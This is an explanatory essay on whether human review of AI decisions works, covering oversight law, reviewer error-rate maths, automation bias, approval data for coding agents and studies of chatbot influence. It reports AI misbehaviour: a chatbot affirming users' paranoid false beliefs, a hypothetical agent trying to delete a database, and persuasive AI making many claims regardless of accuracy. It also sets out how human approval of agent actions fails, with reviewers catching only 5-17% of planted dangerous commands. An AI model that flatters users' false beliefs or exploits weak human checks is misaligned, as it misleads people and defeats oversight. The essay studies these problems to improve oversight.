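Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. McClune (2026) complains in an opinion article, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, that nobody specifies how to carry out the oversight requirement or who the responsible person is. The AI Act does name the qualities that person needs, but employers must work out how much training or time is enough.

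Rules about work can be more specific. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Those who oversee the automated systems must have competence, training and authority, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for overriding an automated decision. Workers can request a review and must receive a reply within two weeks. National governments have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into their own laws. Until they do, a worker generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company.

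California's law of 30 September 2026 targets decisions by AI alone to fire someone. A ban on AI-only decisions leaves open how much a manager must contribute before a decision is no longer AI-only. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* found that American bills vary considerably on this point. Some prohibit businesses from "solely relying" on AI, some require a human to be the final decision-maker, and others call for "review", "meaningful review" or "significant oversight". A manager who signs a list of dismissals without reading it is arguably the final decision-maker but has not reviewed anything.

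### Five common elements

These rules differ in wording and consequences, but they and the guidance on them repeatedly refer to a reviewer's authority, competence, information, time and independence. The example of the caseworker's two days shows how these five elements apply.

| Element | What the reviewer needs | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to reject or change the output | She overrides the refusal | She has the same power |
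| Competence | Enough knowledge of the subject and the system to recognise an error | She knows that an insurance payment is not income | She has the same knowledge |
| Information | The relevant facts, including those the system lacks | She opens the file | She has access to the files but goes by the recommendations |
| Time | Long enough for a decision of this weight | She can study the claim | Sixty claims are waiting |
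| Independence | Freedom to form and act on her own view | She disagrees without difficulty | Only disagreement requires written reasons |

Monday's decision would probably pass any of these tests. On Friday the caseworker meets the requirements of authority and competence, which are the easiest for an employer to document, but she hardly has a chance to use either. Under Article 22, those sixty decisions probably count as solely automated, so the office would need adequate safeguards and a law authorising the decisions. In Britain, the office would more likely have to inform the claimants and offer them a human review. That review would be of little use if another caseworker did it under the same conditions.

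The criterion of adequate review time has the weakest basis in the statutes, none of which specifies how much time a reviewer needs. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, declines to name a figure because the time needed depends on the context, but it warns employers about daily quotas. An official deciding whether to stop a family's income should have more time than one checking the spelling of an address.

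Independence is also hard to judge from the outside. The Dutch regulator describes public employment offices in Poland, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change. Staff rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes. The caseworker's supervisor puts milder pressure of the same kind on her by asking for reasons only when she disagrees. He could remove it by asking for a one-sentence reason in every case, or in a random sample that includes approvals.

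The five elements describe a reviewer working alone. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that good oversight also depends on the reviewer's relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected, which the AI Act tends to overlook. The caseworker may need to phone the claimant about the insurance payment, or ask the developers why the system keeps making the same mistake. A right to be heard, which the Uber drivers did not get, is fair to the person under review and also gives the reviewer information.

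None of these rules applies to the musician's choice of a song, because that choice is not a decision about another person. Her contribution matters in copyright law for different reasons.

### Whether review changes anything

An office could provide all five elements without changing any outcome. Suppose the supervisor cuts the caseworker's queue to ten, trains her properly and drops his rule about written reasons. She reads every file, finds the system's two-line explanations convincing, and approves a refusal based on an insurance payment. She would pass most of the legal tests, but the claimant would get the same wrong answer the software would have given without her. This worry is realistic because research has found that reviewers often defer to automated advice. Verfassungsblog (2025) asks whether a person's presence makes automated decisions legitimate by providing accountability,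 or is largely symbolic and corrects little.

The law still has good reasons to concentrate on conditions. A court hearing one claimant's case can find out whether the caseworker had the file, but can only guess what she would have decided without the recommendation. A law requiring her to override 5% of recommendations would force her to introduce errors if the system were usually right. A fair hearing also has some value to a claimant even if the decision stays the same.

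Effects do matter under some of the rules. The SCHUFA judgment relied on what banks usually did with a low score, and the Information Commissioner's Office expects reviewers to have real influence. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that organisations count how often reviewers reject the output, as a starting point for further investigation. It also recommends testing reviewers with planted errors and sometimes giving them cases to decide without the algorithm. It warns that monitoring can itself make reviewers less willing to disagree, so an employer has to be careful how it uses the results.

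Planted errors would be particularly useful evidence because the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance with its data protection principles. If the benefits office planted twenty wrongful refusals and the caseworker caught two, the office could hardly keep relying on her signature as proof of meaningful involvement. A low override rate would be much less suspicious if she caught nineteen. None of these laws expressly requires the office to measure how many errors she catches.

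## Effective oversight: when a reviewer improves the result

Oversight is effective only if it leads to better decisions than the benefits office would have made by following the AI system. A diligent reviewer who is willing to overrule the system can still fail this test, because she may correct some of its mistakes but also change some of its correct answers to wrong ones.

### The break-even rule

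Suppose every output is either right or wrong. Let e be the share of outputs that the AI gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. The errors she misses make up e(1 − c) of all cases, and the errors she introduces make up (1 − e)f. The final error rate is therefore:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without her it would be e. She improves the results only if she corrects more than she spoils, so (1 − e)f must be smaller than ec. Rearranged, this gives a limit on how often she can wrongly overturn a correct output:

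f < ec / (1 − e)

If the system decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, a caseworker who catches half the errors corrects 50. She improves the result only if she wrongly changes fewer than 50 of the 900 correct decisions, or about 5.6%. If the system gets only 10 wrong, she corrects 5 and has to wrongly change fewer than 5 of the 990 correct decisions, or about 0.5%.

The table shows how results change as a system improves, if the caseworker reviewing it catches half of its errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct decisions.

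| AI errors per 1,000 claims | She corrects | She spoils | Errors after review | Limit on f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 | 5.6% |
| 50 | 25 | 19 | 44 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 0.5% |

The reviewer removes about a third of the worst system's errors, but when she reviews the best system just as carefully, the result has two and a half times as many errors as the AI made alone. Once the AI's error rate falls below about 3.8%, she adds more errors than she removes. A routine software update could lower the rate past that point without changing anything about her job.

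Her catch rate will probably not stay at 50% either. Developers tend to fix obvious errors first, so the remaining ones may be harder to spot, and she may lose practice at deciding claims herself. But she can keep f very low by overriding only when she knows something the system does not, as she did on Monday with the insurance payment. The rule discourages second-guessing every output but still allows her to correct those she has specific reason to doubt.

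A caseworker who approves everything corrects no errors and introduces none, so c and f are both zero and the error rate stays at e. The office still pays for the review, and it may trust the system more because it believes someone is checking.

### What an error rate leaves out

The rule treats all errors as equally bad, which is unreasonable when one of them could be a catastrophe. If a missed error does harm L and a wrong override does harm M, the limit on f becomes ec/(1 − e) multiplied by L/M. For example, an AI agent might try to delete a company's database once in every 10,000 commands, and a reviewer might catch half of these attempts. If all errors counted equally, she could wrongly refuse only about one safe command in 20,000 before her review did more harm than good. If losing the database is a thousand times as bad as a needless delay, the limit rises to about one in twenty. Human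 review of a very accurate system can therefore make sense, but nobody can estimate e or L well for a disaster that has never happened.

An average also doesn't show which cases go wrong. Copies of one model will usually make the same mistake, while caseworkers' mistakes differ somewhat. If the model treats insurance payments as income, every claimant who has received one may be refused on the same morning. A caseworker who notices the pattern and persuades the developers to fix it prevents far more errors than her own catch rate reflects. If she misses it, the copies will repeat the error until somebody complains.

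Finally, e is defined only when a question has a correct answer. An auditor can say whether an insurance payment counts as income, but people may disagree about whether to recover an overpayment from a family in hardship. The musician's choice among twenty versions of a song has no error rate either, so she cannot use the rule to decide whether to let the generator choose.

### People with AI compared with AI alone

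Many experiments compare people who have AI help with people who don't, which shows whether the AI improves their work. To find out whether people improve the AI's results, researchers also have to test the AI by itself.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone outperformed people, adding people made the results worse than the AI's (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision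 after seeing the AI's output, as in the benefits office.

Two tasks from one of these experiments illustrate the break-even rule well because the AI was right 73% of the time in both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with AI scored 69%, so they made the AI's results worse. If they fixed half of its mistakes, they must have overturned about 24% of its correct answers, above the break-even limit of about 18%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and people with AI scored 90%, so they must have fixed at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

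Most of those systems were older and did not generate text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, covers generative AI and draws on an almost entirely new set of studies, with 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, performed better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the effects came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, such as by handling different subtasks. This finding is exploratory, but it suggests that the common arrangement, in which the machine makes a complete decision and a person then reconsiders it, may be a poor use of both.

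AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for *AutoAnalysis*, and the researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage. They also had a model from a different family audit samples of the work, but acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors. The experiments varied widely, so the averages predict little about any one workplace.

Medical trials have found similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a 2026 trial summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did improve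 with AI, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but the trial did not show that they did better than the AI alone. Written cases don't test examining a patient or deciding what to ask, and in those tasks a doctor may have information the model lacks.

### Automation bias among professionals

Automation bias makes reviewers catch fewer errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, describes a strict way to measure this bias. People record their own judgement before they see the system's advice, and the measure is how often they then abandon a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion. This separates deference from mistakes they would have made without the advice. The paper also cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which faulty decision-support software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

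An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, produced much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

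If 30% of the suggestions were wrong, as in those last 40 mammograms, these rates imply that very experienced readers would have cut the error rate only slightly, to about 29%. Inexperienced readers would have raised it to about 38%, because they missed most of the wrong suggestions and also rejected a fifth of the right ones. The same person can evidently show automation bias and also override too often. However, the suggestions were staged, and the radiologists were not treating real patients.

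Other research suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Many of the studies that found it used online workers who were paid per task and had no stake in what they judged, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. In all four that did not, experts did work like their own. This makes it risky to apply results from online workers to a benefits office, but expertise does not always prevent automation bias, since the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task.

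Expertise may also reduce the benefit of good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, a language model's suggested diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. When the model's output was biased, the less experienced doctors lost much of that benefit. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice left them less accurate than with no advice. An employer who looks only at average accuracy could miss this harm, because the gains on ordinary cases may outweigh the losses on the cases where the reviewer was supposed to help.

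Effort also affects whether reviewers correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. In the benefits office, the supervisor who wants written reasons only for disagreement has similarly made it extra work to disagree.

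The evidence is mixed on whether explaining the system's output helps a reviewer improve the result. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations, while *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI when it explained its output. In a study of doctors cited in *AI Consilium*, visual explanations did not remove the harm done by biased recommendations. An explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake, but a fluent one can also persuade her that a wrong answer is right.

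Bias in an experiment may not carry over to a clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which specialists saw patients with or without an AI assistant's help. A classifier could barely tell the two groups' clinical notes apart, and the researchers take this as strong evidence that doctors did not copy the AI. This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but the trial could not measure how many AI errors the doctors would have caught, because nobody planted errors in the AI's output.

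### Approvals in software work

Programmers have delegated more to AI agents than most professions have, and their tools record nearly every approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. Ten months later the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as before. The study's more cautious estimate, which excludes the effects of company-wide changes, is that AI caused a rise of about 1.5 times.

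The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left at least one written comment on 21%, down from 39%. Approvals without comment stayed at around 50%, while automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Much of the checking moved to software, so the company did not double its output under the same human review.

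Reversals of earlier changes did not become more common. Perhaps the lost human reviews had been catching few problems, or the automated reviewers replaced them well, or the damage had not yet surfaced. He and colleagues interpret the result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since many defects never lead to a reversal and reversals don't measure how easy the code will be to maintain. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to completion than other changes by the same author in the same month, which suggests that people were not simply approving AI code without scrutiny.

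Evidence from public code is also mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may come from a few very active accounts rather than a general tendency to trust AI code.

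Programmers also approve agents' actions as they work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic infers that users move from approving each step (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop"). That is plausible, but people who keep using a product for 750 sessions may differ from those who give up. Users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17% of cases, and to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32%. The data do not measure how often users should have interrupted but didn't.

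For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic tested whether people reviewing permission requests would refuse a dangerous command. It had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

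The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. The company published the figures to justify making an automated check the default, which gave it a commercial interest in the result. But Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe.

The test also shows why a catch rate alone is not enough to judge whether review is worthwhile. Anthropic did not report how often testers refused safe commands. If one command in a thousand were dangerous and a reviewer caught 13.6% of those, her wrong refusals would outnumber her catches once she refused more than about one safe command in 7,000. Her review might still be worthwhile if each dangerous command would do great damage, but nobody should rely on her alone at a 5% catch rate.

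### Reading a low override rate

Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they can clearly still object. They may approve so many requests because they have stopped paying attention, or because nearly all routine commands are fine. Rejecting a plan is not proof of vigilance, since a user may simply prefer a different approach.

From 2014, an algorithm in Polish employment offices sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that staff could change a profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Critics saw this as evidence that staff were rubber-stamping the algorithm's decisions. The staff's fear of being punished for mistakes supports that view, but the low rate of changes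 alone does not.

The override rate is ec + (1 − e)f, where e is the algorithm's error rate, c is the share of errors that staff catch, and f is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override. The override rate alone therefore can't show how well oversight works. If staff override 1% of outputs and never override a correct one, the algorithm might be wrong 1% of the time, with staff catching every error, or wrong 20% of the time, with staff catching only one error in twenty. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because staff may be correcting a bad algorithm or making a good one's results worse.

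An article on Mondaq distinguishes between a stated control, such as a policy requiring human review, the mechanism that makes it work, and the evidence that it worked. A record of approval may not show what the reviewer saw or whether she evaluated it independently. Longer records would help, but a caseworker under pressure could learn to write convincing notes on files she has barely read.

The planted errors that the Dutch regulator recommends help resolve the ambiguity, because the office can use them to measure c. It can measure f by mixing files that a panel has already found to be correct into the same queue. To estimate e, it can have independent experts decide a random sample of ordinary claims without seeing the system's recommendation. Putting the three numbers into the rule then shows whether the caseworker improves the result.

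The office would need to test a reviewer on more files than it might expect. If she catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. For an AI with a 1% error rate, the office must also establish that she wrongly overturns fewer than 0.5% of correct decisions. Even if she overturned none, the office would need about 600 correctly decided files to be reasonably confident that her rate is that low. A small office would have to pool results from many reviewers, which shows whether the process works but not whether a particular reviewer is good at it.

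The planted files also have to resemble real ones. Twelve wrong suggestions in 40 might keep a radiologist more alert than one in a thousand would, and a crude error is easier to catch than one a good model would make. The office must stop planted refusals before they reach anyone, as Anthropic did by changing only the text that testers saw. The office can plant only the kinds of mistake it has thought of, so a good score doesn't show whether the reviewer would notice a new kind.

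### Legitimation and blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued from the evidence on human review that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that requiring oversight can make things worse, because a promise of human review makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable. An agency can then adopt a system it could not otherwise have defended. Responsibility also shifts from the officials who chose the system and the company that built it to the employees who use it.

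Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to submit both to public review before adoption. For the benefits office, this would mean testing whether caseworkers caught planted errors in the new system's output before it decided any real claims. If they caught only one in ten, the department would have to improve the system or the review, or abandon the plan. *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, a 2026 opinion article in FedScoop, similarly argues that, in US federal agencies, governance begins with procurement and somebody must have the power to suspend a system.

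One reply is that Green generalises too far, since people improved on the AI in the bird experiment and some experts doing their own work showed no automation bias. This counts more against his pessimism than his proposal, because a department with capable reviewers should be able to show that they are capable. Another reply is that weak review may be better than none. The caseworker's Monday correction mattered to that claimant whatever the office's average, and abolishing her role would not make the department choose a better algorithm. Green's claim about legitimation is also hard to test, because it depends on whether the agency would have dropped the system without being able to promise human review. His argument is strongest where an agency presents the reviewer as its main safeguard but has never measured what she catches.

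In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human reviewer in a complex automated system can become a "moral crumple zone" who "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, which quotes Elish, also mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. If nearly a third of drivers fail in the same way, the manufacturer can foresee it, and blaming each driver for inattention would leave the design unchanged.

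Reviewers may still need to bear some responsibility, because someone who will never have to answer for a decision has less reason to study it, and the person harmed may be left with nobody to question. Airlines have shown that operators can get better at supervising automation. Pilots learn how its modes can fail and sometimes fly by hand to keep up their skills. The law can also hold the organisation liable. The Dutch regulator, for example, fined Uber. But even when a company is fined, a manager can still discipline the employee recorded as the reviewer.

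A fair employer would match the caseworker's responsibility to what she could realistically have caught. Test results help because they show what the employer knew. If the benefits office had found that caseworkers catch only one error in twenty by the end of a sixty-claim queue, and kept the queue at sixty, it could hardly blame her for missing the insurance payment on Friday.

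## Keeping one's own judgement when AI advises

The benefits office can plant errors among the caseworker's files because somebody else knows the right answers. Nobody knows the right answers for many of the decisions that people make with AI advice. For example, a man might ask a chatbot whether to leave his wife, or how to reply to his brother after a quarrel. No panel of experts can mark his answers. He has full authority over both decisions, but if he just asks what to do and then does it, he contributes nothing of his own.

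### Situational disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. By values they mean lasting principles that guide her across many situations, rather than passing preferences. The definition concerns how she handles her situation, regardless of her freedom or wealth, so a prisoner could be empowered in this sense.

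Their example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. An AI assistant might lead him to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might not mislead him about the facts but pressure him, without his noticing, into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. Or he might understand what is there and want to protect it, but run out of time and submit a public comment drafted by the assistant that does not express his position. The same could happen to a resident who would have favoured the development.

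Much of what worries people about AI does not count as disempowerment under this definition. Changing someone's behaviour does not count, since most technology is designed to do that. Deference does not count either, because children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to let another person decide. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to perceive her situation accurately, judge it by her own values or act on them. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill and changed her habits, but she still gets where she wants to go. The Straits Times mentions drivers who followed their GPS into rivers. They had stopped looking at the road, a skill they still needed.

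The part of the definition about beliefs is very broad. It counts anyone with a false belief as disempowered to some extent, even someone who got the belief by carefully reading a misprinted map. The part about value judgements is hard to apply because it depends on how a person came to change his mind, and the definition includes no test for that. If the resident changes his mind about the forest after a long exchange with an AI, the exchange may have worn him down, or it may have given him a good reason that he now accepts.

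### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for these patterns in a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Transcripts rarely show a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as routine technical help. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 for each kind of potential distortion on a four-level scale from none to severe. It also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely, including the user's vulnerability and emotional attachment to the AI.

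Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The chatbot more often agreed with users' false beliefs than invented falsehoods, which it seldom did. For example, it told users they were right to think relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, and they built further theories on its agreement. In the typical case of distorted action, a user asked for a message to send to a romantic interest, seemed to send it almost word for word, and came back for the next one.

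Rates varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. The figure was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use. The overall average is therefore a poor guide for someone who mostly talks to a chatbot about her marriage.

To validate the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would come within one level of every label except "severe". Ratings in the rarest categories are the least certain. For example, only about 1% of the conversations that passed the screening got a severe rating for distorted beliefs. If Opus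 wrongly gave that rating to one in 200 of the screened conversations, about half of the severe cases would be false alarms, and a test on 50 conversations is too small to rule this out. Screening errors would make the totals too low, and in a separate test Haiku discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most of these users kept believing it. In 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a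 message may never come back to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but they checked the classifiers used to find these cases against only a handful of examples.

The researchers studied changes over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose both overall and within the riskiest topics, most sharply around June 2025. This roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the increase was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or a different group of users may have started leaving ratings.

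Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Their approval was well below average only where there were signs that they had acted against their values, probably because they had noticed. Developers use such ratings in training, so a chatbot could learn to give answers that people like but that leave them worse off. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score candidate answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the rate of disempowering replies.

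The study covers only one company's chatbot, and the researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they could not follow users over time. They also mostly counted opportunities for harm. For example, a woman who sends a drafted message unchanged may have got exactly the words she wanted. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which made both the chatbot and the models that rated the conversations, and outsiders cannot examine those conversations. The findings are unflattering to the company, which counts somewhat in their favour, and the researchers published their prompts so that other companies could run the same analysis.

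### Cognitive surrender

Experimenters can compare people with and without AI advice on questions that have right answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School preprint, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They contrast this with using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps thinking about the problem. They also treat cognitive surrender as a broader disposition than automation bias, which concerns particular errors.

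Researchers gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked on the puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when its answer was wrong they followed it about 80% of the time. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working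 alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Two further experiments, with 485 and 450 people, tested the effects of a 30-second time limit and of payment combined with feedback. Both changed how well people did overall, but people still did much better on puzzles where the AI's advice was correct. Across all the data, the odds of a correct answer were about 16 times as high when the AI was right as when it was wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test tended to be better at resisting it.

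The 80% figure overstates how much judgement people gave up. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones people often give anyway, and people working alone missed more than half of the puzzles, so some of those who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. It is also hard to tell from an answer whether someone never tried the puzzle or tried it and wrongly agreed with the chatbot. Because the researchers set how often the chatbot erred, their results do not show how often people meet such errors in ordinary use.

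### Losing the skill to judge

People who rely on AI for answers may also become less able to work them out on their own. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues as evidence that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI recommendations can become worse at diagnosis without them. To detect this, researchers have to test doctors without AI, because doctors' results with AI can keep improving while their own ability declines. Researchers also have to compare these doctors with similar doctors who have not used AI, since a change in patients or workload could otherwise look like a loss of skill.

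The GPS example suggests that losing such a skill matters when the tool can fail. If the AI were always available and never missed a growth, a doctor who could no longer find one unaided would have lost little, like a driver who cannot read the stars. But she needs the skill if the system goes down or misses a growth that she would once have noticed. A miss is more dangerous than an outage because in an outage she knows she is working without the AI.

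### AI that sets out to persuade

The people in the puzzle experiments had asked for an answer, but an AI system can also try to change someone's mind on another person's behalf. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford.

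In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation lasting a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Their partner was either an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and they weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included the best performers from a large online persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, and the best of them could win up to £1,000.

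| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Coaching did not remove the AI's advantage over human debaters. Forty-three of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but their improvement of about one point was not statistically significant. The AI lost its advantage over these coached debaters only when the researchers made its messages as short and slow as a human's. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

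The number of claims the AI made seems to explain much of this. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers slowed it down, and across the groups the number of claims closely predicted how far people changed their minds. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether people felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. The researchers did not randomly vary accuracy, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between AI and humans. Still, it suggests that the resident who discusses the forest with a persuasive AI could come away better or worse informed, and feel in both cases that he had learned a lot.

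In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity. Compared with the control group, Claude increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect later wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text for longer than most people would give a canvasser. Nobody yet knows whether the effects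 would last or build up if someone talked to the same persuasive AI every day.

### When relying on advice makes sense

Following advice that is better than one's own judgement is not necessarily a mistake. Shaw and Nave concede that surrender may be the best policy when the system is statistically superior, and their data support this more than the word "surrender" suggests. People with a chatbot that was wrong half the time got about 51% of puzzles right (the average of 71.0% and 31.5%), slightly better than people working alone. In the second experiment, under time pressure, regular users of the chatbot got 71% of puzzles right when it was set to answer correctly, compared with 33% for all participants on a puzzle without it. If an AI were right 95% of the time, a person who was usually wrong and could not tell its good answers from its bad ones would do best to follow it every time.

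AI advice can also expand what a person can do. A claimant who was wrongly refused a benefit because the office counted an insurance payment as income could ask an AI to explain why it is not income and to draft her appeal in the terms the office uses. She would not have written the appeal herself, but she would be pursuing her own aim more effectively than she could have alone.

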